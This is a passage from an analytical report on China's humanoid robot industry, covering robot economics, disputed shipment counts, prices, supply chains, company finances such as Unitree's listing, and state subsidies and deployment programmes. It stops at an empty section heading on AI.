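A 300,000-yuan robot that produces half a worker's output on each of two shifts saves 80,000 yuan a year in wages. If one person per shift watches ten robots, supervision costs 16,000 yuan a year per robot, and if yearly maintenance costs 10% of the purchase price, that adds 30,000 yuan. The net saving is 34,000 yuan a year, so the robot would take almost nine years to pay for itself, and would probably be obsolete by then. With fewer interventions, each robot would produce more and each supervisor could watch more robots.

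Aitu estimates that its garment robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. Based on Guotai's wage, a robot that fully replaced one worker per shift would have to cost no more than 120,000 yuan to do this on one shift, or 240,000 yuan on two. A cheap, fast robot could meet that limit, but Xinhua doesn't report the price or output behind Aitu's estimate.

Where wages are twice as high, a factory could pay twice as much for the same robot. This may be one reason Airbus is interested before the robots are worth buying for most Chinese factories. For factories that can't fill their vacancies, the robot's value is the extra production rather than a saved wage.

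Companies also buy humanoids for reasons other than immediate savings. Tam said manufacturers were racing to order them because they feared falling behind competitors such as Tesla. He also said robots at work collect data that will improve later models. Both can be sensible reasons to buy a few robots, so an order is weak evidence that the buyer expects to save money.

### Arms, wheels or legs?

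Factory managers care most about reliability and the share of time a machine is running, and conventional robotic arms usually beat humanoids on both, according to Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association. An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over, and it gets its power through a cable. Xiaomi says machines already do 91% of the assembly process at its car plant, where the body workshop alone has more than 700 industrial robots.

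Humanoids therefore tend to get the jobs that conventional automation has left to people, such as handling soft panels at Xiaomi. If a panel slips or jams, a conventional arm reports an error and stops until someone resets it, whereas Xiaomi's humanoids try again. But this advantage comes mostly from cameras, touch sensors and software, which engineers could also add to an arm on a fixed base.

Wheels are often enough for a robot that has to move around. Galbot's pharmacy robot, Zerith's shop robot and AgiBot's G2 all have them. UBTech also sells a wheeled robot, the Cruzr Y1, for factories and warehouses. On a flat floor, a wheeled base uses less energy than legs and is less likely to fall over while carrying a heavy box.

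Supporters of the human shape reply that people built stairs, doors and tools for human bodies. The analyst Poe Zhao sees potential in homes and care facilities, where a humanoid could use all three with few changes to the building. Lau makes a similar argument for older factories not designed for automation. A humanoid can also move from one production line to another, and Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, says it can do so without hardware changes.

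A robot needs arms and hands more than legs to open doors and use tools, and a robot on wheels can have arms and hands. Stairs are a problem for ordinary wheels, though some quadrupeds with wheels on their feet can climb them. A body that bends is also useful. Xiaomi's robot leans forward and steadies itself with one hand on the edge of a bin to reach panels at the far side, and UBTech says the Walker S3 can work on one knee in a cramped space.

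Whether this flexibility is worth its cost depends on how often the job changes. A factory that makes the same part for five years can spread the cost of setting up an arm over millions of parts. One that changes products every few weeks might save money with a slower robot that moves easily between jobs, provided the robot can learn each new job quickly. After four months, Xiaomi's humanoids could work at three stations. Xiaomi's engineers counted 2,579 standard procedures in 16 typical sections of the assembly workshop. Lou expects factories to test robots on individual steps until 2028, and to start using them on a larger scale for several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030.

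## How do Chinese firms compare with their foreign rivals?

Chinese companies sell far more humanoids than foreign ones, usually at lower prices. American companies lead in the computers and much of the software inside the robots, and Japanese and German companies supply some of the most precise parts. It is much less clear whose robots do the most useful work, because companies publish results from different jobs under different conditions.

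### Why the counts disagree

The highest estimate of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 is more than 50% above the lowest. Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, counted about 19,100 worldwide, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. The market research company IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). ChinaTechNews (2026) reported that a Chinese industry body, the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

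The estimates for 2025 also vary. MERICS gives the lowest. SigmaLive gives Bank of America's estimate, CNMRA gives the alliance's, and *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) gives IDC's.

| Estimate | What it counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERICS | Robots made in China | 12,800 | — |
| Counterpoint | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026 | About 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
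| IDC | Shipments worldwide | About 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments worldwide | — | About 19,100 |
| Bank of America | Shipments worldwide | About 20,000 | — |
| Chinese industry alliance | Shipments by Chinese companies | About 20,000 | Over 30,000 |

Most of the gap between Counterpoint's and Smart Analytics Global's robot counts comes from the two largest makers. Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000, while Smart Analytics Global credits them with 8,400 and 5,900. Wheeled robots do not explain the gap, since both firms include Galbot, whose robots have wheels. As Forbes pointed out, both rank the same five companies in the same order, with Galbot third.

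IDC's total is higher for a different reason. It counts only about 8,600 AgiBot robots, so it must have counted several thousand more from other companies. IDC includes machines with a "semi-human form", so its definition may be looser than its competitors'. ChinaTechNews does not explain the alliance's definition.

Companies' own figures provide a check on outside estimates. Unitree (2026) said it built more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, excluding wheeled robots. IDC had estimated about 5,000. Counterpoint gave Unitree 27% of 2025 installations, or about 4,300, according to Robotics and Automation News. Some delivered robots may not have counted as installed, but outside estimates can be a fifth too low even for a leading company.

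The figure of 12,800 robots made in China looks too low as well. Unitree's 6,500 and the roughly 5,000 that AgiBot shipped would leave only 1,300 for everyone else, but IDC found that three other Chinese companies shipped about 1,000 each.

Gan Xiaobin, an official at China's industry ministry, said in July 2026 that the country expected to build more than 100,000 humanoids that year. That is much higher than forecasts of worldwide shipments, which Counterpoint puts at more than 50,000 and Smart Analytics Global at nearly 60,000. Companies build more robots than they deliver, but if the whole industry had Unitree's 2025 ratio of production to deliveries, 60,000 deliveries would mean only about 71,000 robots built. To reach 100,000, the industry would need a very fast pace in the second half of the year, a large stock of unsold robots or a broader definition of a humanoid.

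Past forecasts have often been too low. Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for humanoid robot shipments in China in 2026 from 14,000 to 28,000, then raised it to 50,000 in June, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again*. The forecast covers only sales to outside customers, not prototypes or robots that companies build for their own use.

Chinese makers dominate in all these counts. Smart Analytics Global gives them more than 97% of shipments. IDC's figure of 77.9% for China is lower, probably because it refers to the share of robots that went to buyers in China, wherever the maker was based.

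### Who buys humanoids?

More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the production of training data, according to Counterpoint. About 19% worked as guides or in other services. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier. It and Counterpoint can both be right only if Smart Analytics Global counts many robots used as guides, shop assistants and rented performers as commercial. Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful because it shows factory work separately.

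The leading companies have different customers. Research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue, and industrial uses about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which cites Unitree's filing for its stock-market listing. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with firms that rent out robots for shows. Leju sells its Kuavo to training centres.

AgiBot also has some large single deployments. Since 24 September, more than 300 of its robots have given performances and tours at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China. Another 100 work as shopping guides in Asda stores, where the X2 operates for more than ten hours a day.

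A university that buys a humanoid for research is a real customer but may never need a second one, whereas a factory that saves money with ten robots has a reason to order a hundred. Z Finance (2026) makes a similar distinction in *宇树上市首份季报*, saying that investors now ask who is paying and whether the same customers will buy again. State buyers also matter, as the next section explains.

The alliance estimates that about 30% of Chinese humanoids went abroad in 2025, and that 30% of those went to North America. That would be about 1,800 robots in North America. IDC found that Figure, Agility and Apptronik, three of the best-known American makers, had each shipped only tens of robots. So North American customers probably bought many more humanoids from China than from these three companies. The United States has since restricted imports of new models (see the later section on trade).

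### Prices

MERICS puts the price of Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, compared with roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and more than €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. The G1 is only 132 cm tall, so MERICS is generous in calling the models comparable. Tesla does not yet sell Optimus to the public, so the figure for that robot is not a selling price. Elon Musk's target is about $20,000 at high volume, but Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts alone for an earlier version cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volume.

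Full-size Chinese humanoids cost much more than the G1. UBTech shipped 1,079 of them in 2025 and had humanoid revenue of $122 million, or about $113,000 per robot, though some of that revenue came from related equipment and services. IDC put the whole industry's revenue at about $440 million from nearly 18,000 robots, or only about $24,000 each. The typical humanoid that China sells is therefore small and cheap, and comparing its price with that of a full-size American machine exaggerates the Chinese advantage.

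Prices of Chinese humanoids are falling. The average price of Leju's full-size Kuavo dropped 26% in 2025, to about $46,000. Morgan Stanley expects the average humanoid price to fall 15% in 2026 and then recover modestly.

Rental rates have fallen even faster. A dancing robot now rents for $440 to $600 a day, down from about $1,500 last year, according to Kevin Li of the rental platform Sharebot. At last year's rate, a rental firm could recover the roughly $14,000 price of a G1 in nine or ten days of rentals. It now needs 23 to 32 days, not counting the cost of transport and an operator. Renting out robots can still be profitable, but the steep fall suggests that the supply of robots for hire grew faster than the demand for shows.

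### Who makes the parts?

China's advantage is greatest in the robot's body, especially the motors and batteries. The table compares Chinese and foreign firms on each layer of a humanoid and shows how direct the evidence is for each.

| Layer | Who is ahead | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Motors and gears | Japan in quality, China in cost | Expert ratings and robot prices |
| Precision screws | Germany and Japan | Market share |
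| Magnets | China | Control of rare-earth supply |
| Batteries | China | Inferred from electric cars |
| Onboard computers | United States | Chinese companies' purchases |
| Simulation software | United States | Chinese companies' use of it |
| AI models | United States, probably | Test scores, with many models missing |

Much of the Chinese advantage comes from the car industry. An electric car and a humanoid both need compact batteries, powerful electric motors, cameras and software that can interpret a scene. GAC, a carmaker, uses batteries derived from electric cars in its GoMate robot. Robot companies can also buy lidar that suppliers already produce for driver assistance, so car buyers have paid for much of the development. Companies can then test the finished robots in car plants.

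According to MERICS, China controls 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts. This is evidence of a broad industry, but it doesn't measure the quality of the parts. A Chinese report from ZY&YR Innovation Hub, cited by MERICS, graded countries on motors, gears, screws and sensors. It gave Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. It ranked American companies first in computing and robot hands.

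Unitree develops its most important parts itself, and its managers describe this as the key to controlling costs (郑, 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). Imports still make up about 20% of its raw materials.

#### Foreign screws

Some robot joints use a ball screw, a threaded rod that runs through a nut, with small steel balls between them. When a motor turns the rod, the nut moves along it in a straight line with very little friction. The thread has to be extremely accurate because errors in it cause errors in the robot's position.

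Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK make 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. Chinese firms' dependence on these suppliers varies by design, since a robot can use motors and gears alone in its joints. Chinese screw makers could also narrow the foreign lead as orders grow, because they learn from volume and most of the world's humanoid manufacturers are now in China.

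#### Nvidia

Most large Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products, often at several stages of development. Unitree trains its control policies in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's software for reinforcement learning. Galbot built its collection of simulated hand grasps with another Nvidia program, Isaac Sim. The trained networks often run on an Nvidia Jetson computer inside the robot.

Dependence on Nvidia's Jetson computers is probably more serious than dependence on its Isaac Lab software. Isaac Lab is open-source, so Nvidia could not easily take it back from companies that already have it, although it runs on Nvidia's graphics cards. A robot maker that lost access to Jetson modules would have to redesign its electronics, adapt its AI models to another chip and check that they still ran fast enough to keep the robot upright. MERICS notes that American export controls have not focused on this type of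 chip but could as it becomes more powerful.

Foreign robot makers depend on China too. Chinese parts are getting cheaper so quickly that foreign competitors struggle to keep up, according to Ming Lee of Bank of America. Teams at RoboCup, an international robot football competition, used to bring their own humanoids. In 2026 almost all used Chinese ones, said Kim Ho-joung, a manager at the South Korean robot maker AeiROBOT. Even if many Chinese humanoid companies go bankrupt, their suppliers will probably survive.

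### Unitree's accounts

Unitree makes a profit, which is unusual among humanoid companies. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from 郑 and from 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, and those for 2026 come from Z Finance.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 159 | 393 | 1,699 | 1,817 |
| Net profit (million yuan) | −11 | 95 | 278 | 387 |
| Gross margin, humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% | — |
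| Gross margin, robot dogs | 44% | 52% | 57% | — |

Unitree's overall gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) was about 60% in 2025, compared with roughly 30% at UBTech and 43% at Dobot, a Chinese maker of robot arms, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?*. Making its own parts helps Unitree's margin, as does selling to laboratories, which care less than factories about how quickly a robot pays for itself.

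Unitree's margin on humanoids fell because it moved from the large H1 to the cheaper G1. It earned 868 million yuan from humanoids in 2025, or roughly 160,000 yuan per robot delivered. That is also Guotai Securities' break-even price for a factory humanoid, but a G1 cannot yet replace a worker.

Unitree's costs have recently risen by more than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but net profit fell 17% to 113 million. In the first quarter, revenue rose 69% and profit fell 53%, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

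Excluding one-off items, Unitree's profit for the first nine months fell 19%. Reported net profit rose 271% because a one-off cost of about 349 million yuan for share-based payments had made the year-earlier profit very small.

Higher spending explains most of the decline. Unitree's research costs in the third quarter were three and a half times as high as a year before and took up 19% of revenue. Most of the increase went on AI models, computing power, new staff and new products. Sales costs for the first nine months tripled, partly because of promotion such as the Spring Festival Gala. Gross margin also fell, from 58% in the first quarter to 51% in the third. Over the nine months, Unitree made 284 million yuan more gross profit than in the same period of 2025 but spent 327 million more on research and sales.

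#### The August listing

Unitree listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 19 August 2026. It sold 10% of the company at 150.80 yuan a share and raised about 6.1 billion yuan. China Daily reported that large investors had offered to buy about 2,760 times as many shares as were initially set aside for them.

Unitree's share price rose as high as 1,100 yuan on the first day of trading, then fell to 404 in mid-October. By 23 November it had recovered to 708, which valued the company at 286 billion yuan (more than $40 billion), according to Zhang (2026) in *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*. Nothing in the accounts explains swings of this size over three months. An industry analyst quoted by Zhang attributed part of the November rise to short-term speculation.

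In late October, Unitree's shares cost 465 times its yearly profit per share, compared with an average of 38.5 times for makers of general equipment, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). At the same share price, Unitree's profit would have to grow about twelvefold to bring its ratio down to that average. Investors are therefore betting on robots that can do much more than today's, and Unitree has warned that slow commercialisation could lower its valuation.

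The listing gave Unitree money to invest while its operations generate little cash. It had 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, but its operations had brought in only 194 million yuan in nine months. Unitree will spend about 2 billion yuan of the new money on AI models, where it is weaker. A drop in foreign sales would hurt the company, because customers abroad provided 44% of its main revenue in 2025.

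Other robot makers may find it harder to go public. Z Finance cites a September Reuters report that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid companies' listings because of concerns about high valuations and income from state-backed projects. One large brokerage told the Chinese news service Cailian that it had received no such instruction.

### AgiBot and UBTech

AgiBot has overtaken Unitree in revenue as well as humanoid shipments. It took in nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, while Unitree took in 1.15 billion. AgiBot's revenue for all of 2025 was 1.05 billion yuan. By September it had built a total of 20,000 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

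AgiBot did not announce a profit with these figures, so they do not show whether it earns money on each robot. It also invested in more than 20 businesses in the year and a half to April, and Counterpoint describes the rental platform Sharebot as part of its strategy. A sale to an independent rental firm is better evidence of demand than a sale to a business the maker supports, but AgiBot's shipment totals do not separate the two kinds of sale.

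UBTech sells fewer, more expensive robots, mainly for industrial work. It has raised its 2026 target for Walker S shipments to 5,000, up from between 2,000 and 3,000. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first six months, so it would need to deliver more than four times as many in the second half. Large state contracts signed late in 2025 make growth likely, but the target looks ambitious.

### The foreign rivals

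Smart Analytics Global says Chinese makers had more than 97% of the humanoid market in the first half of 2026. If so, all other makers together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in those six months, while AgiBot alone shipped about 600 every two weeks. The table compares the three Chinese companies with the main American makers and 1X, which began in Norway. A dash means there is no clear figure.

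| Company | Output | Price | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (Optimus) | Internal testing in 2025 | Target of about $20,000 | No useful factory work as of January 2026 |
| Figure | Tens in 2025 | — | 1,250 hours in a car factory; 56% success in 30 unfamiliar homes |
| Boston Dynamics (Atlas) | — | Over €120,000 | Mostly videos |
| Agility (Digit) | Tens in 2025 | — | Over 100,000 boxes moved in a warehouse |
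| 1X (NEO) | — | $20,000 | Housework, partly by teleoperation |
| AgiBot | 9,700 in half a year | — | 2,283 factory tasks in eight hours without an error |
| Unitree | Over 7,000 in half a year | About €11,650 (G1) | 91% success at acrobatics |
| UBTech | 921 full-size in half a year | About 640,000 yuan | 30–50% of a worker's output |

The Chinese lead in output is so large that no reasonable change of definition would reverse it. The results in the last column come from different jobs, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Chinese robots hold the running records, but the best-known American humanoids did not enter the races where those records were set.

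Tesla is the hardest company to compare with the others. It has car factories, AI researchers and ample money, so its low output may reflect a decision to wait for better software. Musk said on 18 November that Optimus could wash dishes and take out the rubbish within 12 to 18 months. He has a long record of predicting dates that are too early, and his forecast is little evidence of what the robot can do now.

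### Robot dogs

Chinese companies also lead the quadruped market, which is larger than the humanoid market. Makers shipped about 35,000 robot dogs in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures reported in Yicai Global's *Industrial-Grade Robodogs Make Up 40% of Global Shipments in First Half* (2026). Four Chinese companies had the largest shares: Unitree with 37%, AgiBot's spin-off AgiQuad with 16%, Genisom AI with 13% and Deep Robotics with 10%.

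About 40% of the robots went to industrial work, where the ranking is different. AgiQuad leads with nearly 28%, just ahead of Deep Robotics with 26%, and Unitree is fourth with 18%. These shares imply that Unitree shipped about 13,000 robot dogs but only about 2,500 to industry, while nearly all of Deep Robotics' machines went there.

Unitree's robot dogs are cheap enough for hobbyists and schools. From 2023 to 2025 it sold 33,294 of them for about 1.05 billion yuan, an average of roughly 31,500 yuan each. Low prices and good balance are less decisive for industrial buyers, who need heavier machines that can carry gas detectors or thermal cameras and want a supplier that can adapt the robot to a particular plant.

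Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 90,000 robot dogs in 2026 and a market worth over $10 billion by 2030. It expects inspection and security patrols to account for about 60% of use. This forecast is safer than most for humanoids because robot dogs already do those jobs.

### Does selling more robots lead to better AI?

Many people in the industry expect China's lead in sales to produce a lead in AI. Robert Wu, a technology investor in Shanghai, argues that AI models need data, and that collecting it requires many robots. MERICS sees a parallel with electric cars, which Chinese companies first learned to build cheaply before catching up technically.

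So far, this lead is an inference. Unitree trained one of its 2026 models, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, on only about 2,500 hours of data from real robots. Half an hour from every humanoid it delivered in 2025 would have added up to more than that. Most customers probably don't send their recordings back, and recordings of robots dancing at weddings are of little use for training a model to handle cups. Xiaomi, which sells hardly any humanoids, collected more than 100,000 hours of data by having people use handheld grippers.

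The comparison with cars also has a weakness. When China expanded production of electric cars, buyers already knew what a car was for and could use a cheaper one at once, but a factory can use a cheaper humanoid only if the robot can do the work.

Sales could still help if more of the robots went into factories and shops and their owners shared the data. AgiBot has proposed a measure called Worken, or "effective intelligent working hours", which combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and how much they produce. Buyers would learn far more from this measure than from shipment figures if Chinese and American companies both published it and outsiders could check it.

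## What does the Chinese state do, and has it sped up progress?

State support has very probably increased the number of humanoids that Chinese companies build, and probably made them somewhat cheaper. There is little evidence so far that it has made them better at useful work. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, because private investors were already backing robot companies and Chinese factories already made most of the parts.

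Industrial policy means government action to build up a chosen industry through plans, money, purchases, standards and rules. In China, the central government picks the industries, while provinces, cities and state-owned companies supply much of the money and place many of the orders.

### National plans

Robotics was one of ten priority sectors in Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan to reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology, including robot motors, gears and sensors. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025) lists the later plans. A 2021 plan aimed to make China a world leader in robot innovation by 2025. A 2023 plan promoted robots in factories, hospitals and homes, and the industry ministry issued guidance on humanoids that November.

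The government included embodied AI in its 2025 annual work report. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) lists it among the industries that should become new sources of growth, according to Chinese government media.

A national plan works through local officials and the managers of state-owned companies, who learn from it what the leadership wants and have career reasons to act on it. The plan itself gives companies no money directly. Between 2024 and June 2026, local governments in 18 provinces and cities issued more than 40 policy documents supporting robot training centres, according to CAICT, the Chinese government's telecoms research institute. Yu reports that the state also committed to shifting a sizeable part of its technology incentives from electric cars to robotics.

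### Funds, subsidies and free space

Some of the money reaches companies through guidance funds. A government puts in part of a fund's capital, the managers raise the rest from other investors, and the fund buys shares in young companies. The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund and three regional funds are to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, according to MERICS, or an average of 50 billion yuan a year. Robot companies share that money with companies developing other new technologies.

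Cities have their own funds. Shenzhen created a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, and a Beijing fund from 2023 offered companies up to 30 million yuan to build their first products sooner, according to a May 2025 Reuters report in Gulf Today. The same report said that authorities had allocated more than $20 billion to the humanoid sector over the previous year. That is about 45 times what the whole industry earned from humanoids in 2025, so companies had probably received only a small part of it. The total may include funds that will spend their money over many years.

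Subsidies come mostly from cities and districts. The examples in the table are from a government notice in Minhang, a district of Shanghai; Gulf Today; and the Reuters investigation in SigmaLive. A dash means there is no clear figure.

| Place | Support | Most a company can get |
|---|---|---|
| Minhang | 30% of the cost of developing a part, once it is on sale | 30 million yuan |
| Minhang | 30% of computing costs for major research | 5 million yuan a year |
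| Wuhan | Payments for reaching purchasing and sales targets, plus free offices | 5 million yuan |
| Beijing E-Town | Sales subsidies, free workspace, help with computing, vouchers for buying data | — |

If a Minhang company spends 40 million yuan developing a new joint and 10 million on computing, it can get back up to 12 million of the development spending and 3 million of the computing spending. It must pay at least 35 million itself, which gives it a reason to avoid hopeless projects. Wuhan's payments are easier to misuse because they reward sales, whether or not the buyer has any work for the robot.

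Some local governments also give buyers a discount on humanoids. Free space and fast permits may matter as much as cash. In May 2026, the components supplier Lingyi iTech opened a robot factory in E-Town four months after starting to plan it, and its vice president credited the city's help.

Subsidies can make up much of a small company's profit, as the 42% share at Deep Robotics shows.

### The state as a customer

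Chinese governments spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million in the same period of 2025 and $6 million in that of 2024. Reuters calculated these figures from nearly 1,000 completed tenders, which also covered training systems, other equipment and demonstration projects.

The $230 million is about 1.5 billion yuan. Over the same six months, AgiBot's and Unitree's total revenue plus UBTech's sales of full-size humanoids came to about 3.7 billion yuan. Public spending equaled about two-fifths of that total, although some of that spending went to other suppliers. State purchases in all of 2023 came to only 4.7 million yuan, according to Gulf Today.

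UBTech depends heavily on state orders. In the last quarter of 2025, it won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned companies, slightly more than its humanoid revenue for the whole year. It also won an $18 million tender from the Guangxi regional government to equip the training centre in Liuzhou.

The Liuzhou centre was meant to sell robot-training data to factories. Three of its staff told Reuters that it had no clear path to profitability because it was expensive to run and its data sold for low prices. The purchase of UBTech's robots for the centre gave the company revenue and the robots some practice, but it is not evidence that any factory wanted the robots.

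In April 2026, the power company State Grid announced a much larger plan to buy $1 billion of robots. It is state-owned, but it also has substations to inspect, and robot dogs can already do that. Some of its orders would therefore probably continue after the government's campaign ends, whereas orders for training centres probably would not.

According to the Reuters investigation, government purchases and subsidies have created the demand for humanoids so far, rather than market forces. That fits UBTech better than Unitree, which earned 44% of its main revenue abroad in 2025. (Unitree's Chinese customers include many universities, though, and most of those run on public money.)

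### Shared training centres

By the end of June 2026, China had more than 70 centres where people guide robots through tasks to record training data, and another 46 were being built or planned. Governments usually provide land, money or policy support, and a robot company or research institute runs the centre.

A centre covering several thousand square metres costs from tens of millions to more than 100 million yuan. The robots are the largest expense. CAICT estimates that a 50-million-yuan centre recording 100,000 hours a year would need more than three years to recover its costs, even if it sold every hour it recorded.

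It probably won't sell every hour. CAICT expects the centres already open to record roughly ten million hours in 2026. Data from real robots sells for from a few hundred to more than a thousand yuan an hour. Even at 300 yuan, ten million hours would cost 3 billion yuan, about as much as the world's humanoid makers earned from their robots in 2025. Those makers are the centres' main customers, so a glut is likely, which would help explain the low prices in Liuzhou.

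Small companies can still benefit. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot company in Hangzhou, said that training data for a single application could once cost tens of millions of yuan, but that a company could now get everything it needed at a shared base (Xinhua, *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom*, 2026). Guangdong's provincial centre also introduces robot makers to hospitals, factories and energy companies that might use their machines.

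### The June 2026 programme

In June 2026, the industry ministry and SASAC, the agency that oversees state-owned companies, launched a programme to move robots into ordinary workplaces. It covers Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Hubei, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. Each of these places must choose at least 20 training sites, and each participating company owned by the central government at least ten, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*.

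These sites are much smaller than the training centres. The notice allows a single workstation, service point or emergency post to count as a site. Each province's sites must cover at least two of three fields: industry, services, and specialised work such as rescue.

The programme is meant to work in four steps:

1. An employer opens a site, alters it as little as possible and sets measurable goals.
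2. The employer, a robot maker, parts suppliers and researchers form a consortium. They agree who owns the results and how to share the benefits.
3. The robots train on the job. The employer or an outside body then tests their success rate, efficiency, safety, reliability and cost.
4. If a robot passes, the province or company installs more of them at similar sites.

As an example of a suitable goal, the Chinese government's planning form describes ten robots taking over from workers who plug in connectors to test car-sized battery packs. The connectors carry several hundred volts, and plugging them in can produce dangerous sparks. Each robot must place the connector to within half a millimetre, finish in 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time.

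A robot working at that pace would make 240 attempts an hour and could fail two or three of them and still pass. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 consecutive attempts without a failure to show that a robot meets the 99% goal, which would take this robot 75 minutes. Few demonstrations have such a precise target. If the provinces published their results in the same form, those results would be among the best evidence available on humanoids at work.

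The programme also promotes leasing and pay-per-use. A customer who pays only for completed work takes little risk, and a robot maker that accepts such terms must be fairly confident in its machine.

The notice sets no single budget. The industry ministry explained in a Chinese government newspaper that provinces are to pay from their own special funds and reward schemes, and that the two ministries promise to favour strong performers in later policies, standards and projects. This gives everyone involved a reason to report success, so tests by outside bodies will be more credible than an employer's own.

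#### What the 10,000 target means

The programme is supposed to produce more than 100 valuable uses and reach a scale of about 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, but accounts of the second goal differ. Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) describes it as more than 10,000 humanoids in commercial use, while Tian's *From dance to factory floor* (2026) describes it as supporting the deployment of 10,000 units. The Chinese text is looser, referring only to forming the "capacity" for deployment on a scale of ten thousand, and it covers robot dogs as well as humanoids. Officials could therefore declare the goal met with far fewer than 10,000 humanoids at work.

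On 19 October, Wei Wei, an official at the industry ministry, said companies were testing and using robots in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants, shops and homes (Gao, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). The ten provinces' quotas alone total 200 sites, so participation looks good. But Wei did not say how many robots were in regular use, or how many of the settings were still at the trial stage. Final reports from the provinces and companies were due on 30 November.

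Counterpoint's shipment figures allow a rough estimate of whether the industry will reach 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by December. In the first half of 2026, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses worldwide, and slightly more became guides or did other service work. The target is well within reach if guides count, but the industry will probably miss it if only robots that regularly do factory or warehouse work count. In June, Chinese government media reported that AgiBot, which has one of the best factory results, planned to have just 100 of its G2 robots deployed by the third quarter.

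Shao Hao, head of the robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that six months was not long but that a concentrated effort could help companies settle on workable designs sooner. Even failed trials would help, provided the companies share what went wrong.

### Has state support increased output?

State policy has almost certainly sped up progress, though it is hard to say by how much. At the industry's average price in 2025, about $24,000, the $230 million of public spending would buy about 9,600 humanoids. At UBTech's average of about $95,000, it would buy 2,400. Makers shipped about 22,000 in those six months, so governments directly bought between a tenth and two-fifths of them, or fewer if much of the money went on other equipment. These figures may not include purchases by state-owned companies.

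Without those orders, output would still have grown quickly. Companies had begun rushing into humanoids before the 2023 guidance, and foreign customers, private rental firms and laboratories would have kept buying. UBTech, however, would probably have grown much more slowly.

Policy has had a greater effect on factory capacity. Lingyi's initial target for its plant in E-Town is 10,000 robots a year, rising to 500,000 by 2030. Bank of America expects worldwide sales of 1.2 million humanoids that year, so the plant could supply about 40% of them. But the bank assumes that sales will more than double every year from 2025. If they grew by 50% a year instead, they would reach about 150,000 in 2030, less than a third of Lingyi's target.

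### Has it made the robots cheaper?

The Chinese state has probably sped up progress, but mostly through its earlier support for other industries. Chinese suppliers can make up to 90% of a humanoid's components, Gulf Today reported. Zhang Miao of the Beijing start-up CASBOT said that a part requested from a supplier in the morning might arrive the same afternoon. This supplier network grew up around electronics and electric cars, so robot companies would have had it without any humanoid policy, although subsidies contributed some of the car industry's growth.

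Prices were also low before the state became a large customer. By May 2025, some start-ups were selling humanoids for 88,000 yuan. Public purchases in 2024 totaled only 214 million yuan.

The results of long-term support can be uneven, as two components show. Many robot joints contain a harmonic drive, a compact gear with a flexible toothed ring. A Japanese company has about 80% of the world market, but the Chinese company Green Harmonic makes about 26% of sales in China, which Cheung attributes largely to investment driven by government policy. China has made less progress with planetary roller screws, which move a robot's limbs in a straight line under heavy loads. Japanese and European companies still had about 90% of the Chinese market in 2022, seven years after Made in China 2025 began. Making the screws takes dozens of machining steps and requires specialised equipment and skilled workers,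 which can't be acquired quickly just by spending money.

Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid would cost about $35,000 by the end of that year and could cost $17,000 by 2030 if most came from China. State orders may help suppliers reach the lower cost sooner by letting them build larger production lines. Wei Kai of CAICT expects robot orders under the June programme to speed up the development of Chinese motors, gears and sensors.

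When many companies sell similar robots, they may cut prices so far that they can no longer fund research. An official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, has acknowledged this risk, according to MERICS. Unitree has so far increased its research spending sharply, but it has billions of yuan from its stock-market listing, money that most of its rivals don't have.

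### Has it improved the AI?

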